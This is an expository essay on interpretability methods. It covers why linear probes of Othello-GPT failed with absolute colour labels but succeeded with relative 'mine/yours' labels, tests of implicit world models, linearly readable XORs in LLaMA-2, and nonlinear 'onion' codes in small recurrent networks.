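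Edits with the factored probe changed the predicted moves almost perfectly in 1,000 test positions, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. They tried many combinations of edit strengths for each position, so the result shows how well the edits can work when the strengths are chosen for each position, rather than how well one fixed setting works. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with separate squares and colours.

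### When the game breaks the rules

Board probes have mostly been tested on legal games. Testing them on illegal moves would show whether the model updates the board sensibly in games unlike any in its training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied illegal moves in Othello-GPT, but they report the accuracy of probes with relative labels only on legal play, where it was 99.4% after layer 6. They determined whose turn it was with a program that replays each game, rather than by counting odd and even moves, so their labels stay correct when a player passes.

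They came closest to testing how the board changes when they compared pairs of legal moves from the same position. In each of 1,000 pairs, one move flipped exactly one disc and the other left that disc unflipped. The gap between the probe's scores for "mine" and "yours" on that disc differed by about 14 points between the two moves, so the activations clearly reflect the flip.

They also trained linear probes to classify the latest move as legal or illegal. To create illegal moves, they took positions from 800 games and replaced the move played with one that broke a rule. The probe was 89% accurate. Given one legal and one illegal move at random, it would score the illegal one as more likely to be illegal about 94% of the time. Another probe also had to identify whether an illegal move landed on a filled square, failed to trap any discs, or would have been legal only for the other player.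 It was 78% accurate.

Some illegal moves can be detected without training a probe. Cao and colleagues measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, and found that illegal moves tended to produce smaller shifts. This may be because a legal move always flips discs, so more of the board changes. Their detector, which compares the shifts before and after a move, ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time.

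None of this shows what board the model represents after an illegal move. The most interesting case would be a move that is legal only for the other player. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so such a move looks like play after a pass, except that the player whose turn it was had a legal move. The new disc could belong to either player. Relative-label probes could show whether the activations represent it as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

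### Does the model hold one coherent board?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can have serious faults even if its moves are legal or probes of it are accurate. They illustrate the point about legal moves with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. Players may drop a disc in any of the seven columns that isn't full. If the columns have 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

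"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two lists that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

Their main example uses taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists of directions and also trained linear probes to read the current intersection:

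| Routes used for training | Valid next turn | Intersections read correctly | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1.00 on the last three measures. Precision is the share of differences between the model's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. The contrast is clearest in the random-walk model, where a probe could read the location 99% of the time but the model failed the compression test for half of the states.

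However, that test is strict. When two routes lead to the same state, the same continuations are valid after both, so the pair scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. A mostly correct map with small errors could therefore score badly. To check whether small errors alone explained the model's score, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. The model's map was much worse, with streets that pointed in impossible directions.

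The researchers then applied the tests to the two Othello models from 2022. The championship model did poorly on both tests and usually failed to treat different openings that led to the same board as equivalent. The model trained on random legal games did well on both. It also kept playing almost perfectly after the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while the championship model failed immediately. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, the network behind most of the probe results, where a test that uses no probes or labels agrees with the probes.

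Vafa and colleagues write that the two models performed similarly on the older measures. Li and colleagues did report different error rates for the two models, both for illegal moves and for nonlinear probes. But those differences give little indication of how completely the championship model fails when a game departs from usual play.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a different standard, calling a model sound if the move it picks is valid after every valid sequence. One invalid move is enough to fail. Othello-GPT fails this standard because its top move was occasionally illegal even in Li and colleagues' test. When Cao and colleagues sampled moves from its full probabilities, 885 of 1,000 games were legal throughout. Evidently, a model's internal board can be accurate enough for probing and editing even if some of the model's moves are illegal.

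In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn defends a position between full understanding and mere imitation. Freeborn argues that neural networks often have internal models of real regularities, but that these models are "fractured". They consist of pieces that work locally, and they often don't match the natural variables of the subject. Othello-GPT fits the first part of this description because it has many neurons for particular lines. Whether it fits the second part depends on which variables count as natural. Its activations match "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and "mine" and "yours" express the legal moves more simply.

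Training on human games may not be enough to explain why the championship model fails, since Karvonen's chess models learned an accurate board from a much larger set of human games. Unusual moves can also affect a model's play while its representation of the board remains intact. After 20 random opening moves, the larger chess model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised the rate to 43.2%, which suggests that the model had partly been predicting the play of weak players. This can't fully explain the championship model's failures, because weak players also make legal moves. Probing that model before and after an unusual move would show whether its representation of the board becomes inaccurate at that point or the model stops using it properly.

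## What a failed linear probe supports, and how to choose its labels

After their linear probes did badly in 2022, Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". Their reasoning fits into three steps:

1. If Othello-GPT stored the board linearly, a linear probe for black, white and empty would read it accurately.
2. The linear probe did not read it accurately.
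3. Therefore Othello-GPT does not store the board linearly.

The logic is valid, and two other teams have since confirmed step 2 by getting even lower accuracies with the same labels. Step 1 is wrong because Othello-GPT stores the board linearly as mine, yours and empty, and no single weighted sum can turn that into black and white for both players' turns. The mistake is easy to make because the two sets of labels carry the same information once the turn is known, but a linear probe's accuracy measures only how much of the information in the activations a weighted sum can extract.

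The failed probe still supports the narrower conclusion that no weighted sum of the activations gives a disc's absolute colour with good accuracy across both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues therefore write that their results do not contradict the earlier paper, since the measurements agree and only the inference from them has changed.

A null result is evidence only about the labels, layer, mix of contexts and kind of probe that were tested. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a success on the same network. In Othello-GPT, switching to relative labels, training separate probes for each player's turns, or adding a hidden layer to the probe was enough. The choice of which network layer to probe mattered less.

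Li and colleagues trained linear probes after all eight layers, but all the probes used the same labels and the same mix of turns. The eight failures therefore shared one cause, and each added little evidence to the others. Poor probe training can also cause a null result, as it probably did for the probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a random network.

One successful probe is enough to show that a network stores something linearly. A failed probe rules out only one description of the state, so showing that the network doesn't store it linearly means ruling out every other description too. Nanda applies the same standard to any claim that a feature is missing from Othello-GPT. He calls it a high bar, because the evidence has to overcome the suspicion that "we didn't look hard enough".

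### Can new labels rescue any linear claim?

If an experimenter can always blame a failed probe on its labels, the linear representation hypothesis may be impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this worry with an example that they credit to Wattenberg. A network with a perfect model of the physical world is calculating the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between them. The researchers could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the network to represent. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

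In this example, though, the later computation favours one answer. If the network goes on to calculate the force, it needs squared distance, just as Othello-GPT needs relative colours to find legal moves.

The wrong label also does much less damage here than in Othello, because squaring keeps distances in the same order. If distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a straight line through the neuron's output explains about 94% of the variation in distance. A probe for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the objects are less than 5 metres apart, would make no mistakes, because it only needs to check whether the output is below 25. In Othello, multiplying by the turn reverses the order in half of the positions, so the linear probe trained on absolute labels did little better than chance on the colours.

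With new labels, the experimenter does work that the probe would otherwise have to do to get from the activations to black and white. In Othello this work is tiny, because the experimenter multiplies every disc's label by the same sign, which the move number gives unless a player has passed. In other cases the experimenter could end up doing the whole task.

In an extreme case, the choice of labels can make a linear probe succeed on any network, even an untrained one. Let b be +1 or −1 depending on which side of zero the activations fall along some direction. Let c be a disc's true colour, also written as +1 or −1 and calculated by an ordinary program, and define a "context" m = c × b. If the disc is relabelled as c × m, the new label always equals b, because c × c = 1, and a linear probe reads it perfectly. Anyone who has m can translate the probe's answer back into black or white, but calculating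 m required the true colour, so the network has contributed nothing. The turn is a fair context by comparison, because it gives only a weak clue to the colour of any particular disc.

The number of possible relabelling rules also grows very fast. k binary context variables give 2^k contexts, and the experimenter can keep or flip a two-way label in each, so there are 2^(2^k) rules. Three variables allow 256 rules, four allow 65,536, and five allow about 4.3 billion. A search through billions of rules on a small dataset would probably find one that worked by luck.

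For Othello, k is 1, and there are four rules: never flip, always flip, flip on black's turns, or flip on white's turns. Reversing every label makes no difference to a linear probe, so the four rules reduce to two choices, absolute labels and relative labels. Nanda therefore had one alternative to try, relative labels, and he applied it to the whole board. Choosing separately for each of the 64 squares would have given 2^64 combinations.

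The probe with relative labels stayed accurate on new games, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But accuracy on new games doesn't rule out the trick with m, which works just as well there, or the possibility that the new labels made the task easier by themselves. To check the second, the baseline needs recalculating. In Othello "yours" is slightly more common than "mine", so by the earlier estimates, always answering "yours" for a filled square gets 52% to 54% of the colours right, compared with about half for always answering "black". This raises the baseline over the whole board by about two percentage points at most, far less than the nearly 25-point gain that Nanda and colleagues measured.

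Editing the activations addresses the trick with m. Pushing them along the "mine" direction made the model play as if one particular disc had changed sides. An edit along an arbitrary direction would change b, but there is no reason to expect it to affect the model's play in that way.

The disagreement between Olah and Wattenberg shows that the result was in doubt beforehand. Nanda understands that Olah had registered his prediction of an underlying linear representation in advance, and he writes that the question "could have gone either way". But Nanda's account is second-hand, and the forecast, as he reports it, didn't name the features, so Olah could still have expected some other pair to work if "mine" and "yours" had failed. Nanda's own guess was riskier because he named the labels before he trained the probe, which could have failed.

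No single failed probe can refute the vague claim that some set of labels would work, so the objection is right about that claim. But it's wrong about a specific proposal, which can fail on new games, fail when the experimenter edits the activations, or turn out to need a context that already contains the answer.

### Checks to make before reading a null result

Finding the problem in Othello-GPT would have taken little work, since most of the checks below need only the saved activations and a few more linear fits.

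The task's symmetries are a good place to start when choosing labels. If a change to the input leaves the correct output the same, the network doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, and a label that differs between them is a poor guess at what it stores. In Othello, the symmetry between the colours suggests relative labels, which don't change when the players swap colours. Rotating the board by 180 degrees also leaves the rules the same, but it moves the legal moves to other squares (C5 becomes F4), so the model still has to distinguish the squares.

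The colour symmetry applies beyond Othello, and Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about models that play Go. But symmetries only show what a network could ignore, and they are harder to find in ordinary language, where an experimenter might have to guess at contexts such as who is speaking or whether a sentence contains a negation.

Once there is a candidate context, fit a separate probe in each of its states and compare the weights. The possible outcomes have different explanations:

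| Separate probes | Weights | Likely explanation | One probe for both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Nearly the same | The activations hold the label itself | Accurate |
| Accurate | Nearly opposite | They hold the label multiplied by the context | Poor |
| Accurate | Unrelated | They hold the label along a different direction in each context | Can work if each direction is quiet in the other context |
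| Poor | Not informative | This context is not the cause | Poor |

Nanda's black-to-move and white-to-move probes gave the second outcome. Correlated features can make weights hard to compare, so it helps to test each probe on the other context too, as Nanda did. If the label flips, the probe will get most of the colours wrong in the other context, which is a much clearer signal than an accuracy near 50%. But each additional yes-or-no context doubles the number of probes and halves the data for each.

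Splitting the errors by class requires no new probe. Li and colleagues used only the three-way labels because they knew that telling filled squares from empty ones was easy. But a three-way score still mixes that easy task with the harder one of telling the two colours apart. By the estimates given earlier, the linear probes got only 53% to 62% of the colours right on filled squares. Those figures show the near-failure on colour much more clearly than the three-way accuracies of 75% to 80%.

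The pattern of errors also helps show what information the probe recovers. If a probe identifies empty squares perfectly but can't tell black from white, it should get the colour wrong on about half the discs and never mistake a disc for an empty square. Its average accuracy over the three classes would be about 67%. If the model stored an imprecise copy of the whole board, the probe should also confuse discs with empty squares.

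An experimenter can also put the context into the probe. With x for the activations and p for the turn, as before, a score with an interaction between them is

s = w·x + p(v·x) + d + ep

where w and v are lists of 512 weights, and d and e are constants. The probe still has no hidden layer, but it now receives every activation twice, once as it is and once multiplied by the turn. On black's turns its weights add up to w + v, and on white's turns they are w − v. So w is half the sum of the two separate probes' weights, and v is half their difference.

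Nanda's two colour probes were nearly opposite, so in this probe w should be close to zero and v should account for nearly all of the prediction. For empty against filled, v should be close to zero and w should account for nearly all of it, since the turn doesn't affect that label. One fit would then show which distinctions depend on the context.

With several contexts, the interaction also needs fewer weights than separate probes. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so separate probes would need 16,384 weights for each score, while one probe that multiplies the activations by each variable in turn would need 3,072. The smaller probe would miss a label that flips according to a combination of two variables, unless the experimenter also added their product.

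If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the next step is to look for a small computation that could replace its hidden layer. For Othello, that computation can be one multiplication. A linear probe predicts the relative colours, and multiplying them by the known turn gives black and white. This conversion loses no information, so the method keeps the linear probe's accuracy and gets slightly more of the absolute labels right than the best nonlinear probe. The comparison slightly favours the simple method because the experimenter supplies the turn, which the nonlinear probe had to extract from the activations. Still, explaining the nonlinear probe's accuracy doesn't require a more complicated code.

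Control labels guard against a probe, or a relabelling, that is flexible enough to fit anything. Hewitt and Liang proposed them in 2019 for probes of language. They gave each word a random label and checked how well a probe could learn these labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy may reflect its capacity to memorize.

The same idea can test a relabelling. In Othello, an experimenter could draw a random sign for each of 59 move numbers and flip the colour labels wherever the sign is −1. Of the 2^59 possible rules, only the alternating rule and its reverse convert absolute labels into relative ones. On average, a random rule agrees with the closer of those two on about 55% of moves. So if relative labels work because they match what the model stores, the predicted accuracy of a linear probe trained on the random labels is only about 55%.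 If the probe scored 90% instead, relabelling alone would explain much of the success.

### When the product is readable anyway

In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can't recover the product of two features that the model stores separately. In some language models, linear probes do seem able to recover such products, even when the products have no obvious use.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were true and false statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks saved the activations at the final full stop and trained linear probes to tell whether exactly one of two things was true: the speaker was Alice, or the statement contained "not". This is an exclusive-or, like the relation between turn, relative colour and absolute colour.

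If the activations held only those two features, a linear probe could again get at most 75% right, but Marks's probes were nearly perfect. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, linear probes could still read the speaker and the negation, but the exclusive-or probe didn't exceed 75%. Training therefore seems to make the exclusive-or linearly readable, though it has no clear use in predicting the next word.

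It is unclear how general this is. One commenter on the post reported accuracies above 90% for each of two features in another language model, but at most 75% for their exclusive-or, and said they had low confidence in the result. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that a model which linearly represents two features also linearly represents their exclusive-or. Linear probes can read whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, and very probably whose turn it is, but they failed to read the exclusive-or of the two, which is whether the piece is black or white. This failure is more convincing because there was more data. Marks had about 3,000 statements, 80% of them for training, and activations of 5,120 numbers.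 Nanda and colleagues had millions of games and only 512 activations per move, so they had a better chance of picking up a faint signal.

Nobody has established why the models differ. One proposal in the discussion is interference. A model might compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could combine these small differences. A commenter also found that random networks made exclusive-ors readable only if the input repeated each feature many times. Repetition alone doesn't easily explain the contrast with Othello-GPT, since training with dropout should have encouraged that model to store features redundantly.

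Limited space could also be a factor. Nanda estimates that the relative board takes two directions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions, which he calls "a major investment". Storing each square's absolute colour in a separate direction would take up to 64 more, and that information doesn't help the model find legal moves. LLaMA-2-13B has ten times as many dimensions but also far more to represent, so we can infer little from width alone.

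For a language model, labels can also mislead when a probe succeeds. A linear probe might work with both absolute and relative labels, even if the model uses only one of them. Testing probes in contexts absent from their training data helps. A probe that Marks trained to recognise true statements from Alice also worked on statements from Bob, but probes trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. Editing the readable features can then show which of them affects the output.

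### A code that no known relabelling fixes

Sometimes a network does store information nonlinearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and store all their information about earlier items in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

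The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in the hidden state, encoded a symbol's position in the sequence by scale. Each symbol had roughly the same direction at every position, but later symbols were added at a smaller scale. To recall the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that output as its next input, removes the symbol from its hidden state, and outputs the largest one left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each layer must be removed before the next can be read.

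A version with a single number shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose there are two symbols, +1 and −1, and the network multiplies the first by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, then adds them up. (The researchers used the factor of 0.4 in a toy model of their own.) The eight possible sequences of three symbols give these sums:

| Sequence | Sum | Second symbol | Second compared with first |
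|---|---|---|---|
| − − − | −1.56 | − | same |
| − − + | −1.24 | − | same |
| − + − | −0.76 | + | different |
| − + + | −0.44 | + | different |
| + − − | 0.44 | − | different |
| + − + | 0.76 | − | different |
| + + − | 1.24 | + | same |
| + + + | 1.56 | + | same |

A linear probe can only choose a cut-off on this line, and no cut-off separates the second symbol's plus cases from its minus cases. The kind of relabelling that worked for Othello also fails. If we label the second symbol "same" or "different" relative to the first, the "same" cases lie at both ends of the line, with the "different" cases in the middle.

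Subtracting the first symbol works, because the remainder is positive exactly when the second symbol is +1. But an experimenter who supplies the earlier symbols is doing computation that the probe is meant to find in the network. Reading the ninth symbol this way would require supplying the first eight.

The table below gives the accuracy of the full networks and of three probes trained on the hidden state after the last input symbol:

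| Size of hidden state | Network's own recall | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 97% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 100% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The onion probe finds the largest symbol, subtracts it at a learned scale and repeats. The probe scores appear to measure accuracy on whole sequences, since guessing a single symbol out of 30 would be right 3% of the time. A probe that scores 1% could therefore still be accurate on the first symbol, and splitting the errors by position would show whether it is.

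These networks give a stronger reason than Othello-GPT not to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent. In Othello-GPT, adding a hidden layer to the probe was enough to recover the board state. In the two smallest GRUs, both linear and nonlinear probes failed almost completely, yet the networks could repeat at least 95% of the sequences from the same hidden states, so those states had to contain the information.

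How a network uses its memory also affected how it encoded the sequence. Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they couldn't use those outputs to remove symbols from the hidden state one at a time. With a hidden state of 64, a linear probe decoded 89% of the sequences, up from 1% for the GRUs that received their outputs. A probe's design should therefore depend on how later computation uses the activations, as well as on which labels suit the task.

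Before arguing for nonlinear storage, the researchers tested for linear codes directly rather than relying on failed probes. They looked for a separate set of directions for each symbol or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and tested these by swapping the corresponding parts of the hidden state between sequences. In the two smallest networks, the swaps worked at most 1% of the time. The same method found linear codes for pairs in a 64-unit network trained without its own outputs as input, so small size alone couldn't explain the failure.

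They then noticed that the smallest networks gradually reduced how much of each new symbol they let in, which suggested that the code was based on size. To test this, they replaced one symbol by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for its position. This worked 83% of the time in networks of size 48 and 87% in those of size 64. When they prevented the scale from changing properly with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

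That is much stronger evidence of nonlinear storage than a failed linear probe, because the researchers identified a code and used it to change the network's output. But successful edits don't prove that a network uses only that code. The onion edits also worked about 95% of the time in the two largest networks, which had a separate linear subspace for each position. The researchers suggest that those networks also close their gates in order, in a pattern that the scaled edits can approximate.

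The result refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store everything linearly, but not the weaker claim that they often do. It is unclear how far the result extends. Onion representations suit memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues note that such representations can't serve as general storage. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn similar codes when many features must fit into limited space, but they tested only GRUs on this one task.
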